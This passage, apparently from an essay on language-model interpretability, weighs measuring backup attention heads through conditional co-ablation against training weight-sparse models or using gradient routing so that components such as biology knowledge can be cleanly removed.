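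### Better measurement or different training

The strongest argument for measuring backups is that it applies to the models people use. A developer can run conditional co-ablation on an 8-billion-parameter model in minutes, whereas weight-sparse training takes far more compute than dense training and has worked only on small models. Measurement also leaves useful redundancy in place, along with any robustness it provides.

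Conditional co-ablation is much better at showing that a backup exists than at ruling one out. It needs a primary set to start from, so it cannot help with a mechanism that nobody has found. It also finds only backups that act on the chosen prompts. Researchers could repeat it, adding the backups from each round to the primary set, until the behavior disappears. But after Gong and colleagues ablated all 11 name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, the right name still led by 1.27 logits, about half its original lead. Removing many more heads might eventually eliminate the lead, but it could also damage computation that every task needs.

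Training a model to have sparse weights could narrow the search for backups. Researchers could trace the possible responses to a missing head through the model's connections, instead of relying only on experiments. This could eventually support a much stronger claim that nothing else can take over for the head, but researchers have yet to show that weight-sparse models have less self-repair. The claim would not extend to a dense model linked to the sparse one by bridges, because the sparse model may omit the dense model's backups.

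The overhead of training without backups is easier to justify when developers know in advance what they want to be able to remove. Gradient routing, for example, kept most knowledge of biology in a removable part of a small model with little overhead. Searching a finished model for every copy of that knowledge could take far longer, and the developers would not know whether they had found them all.
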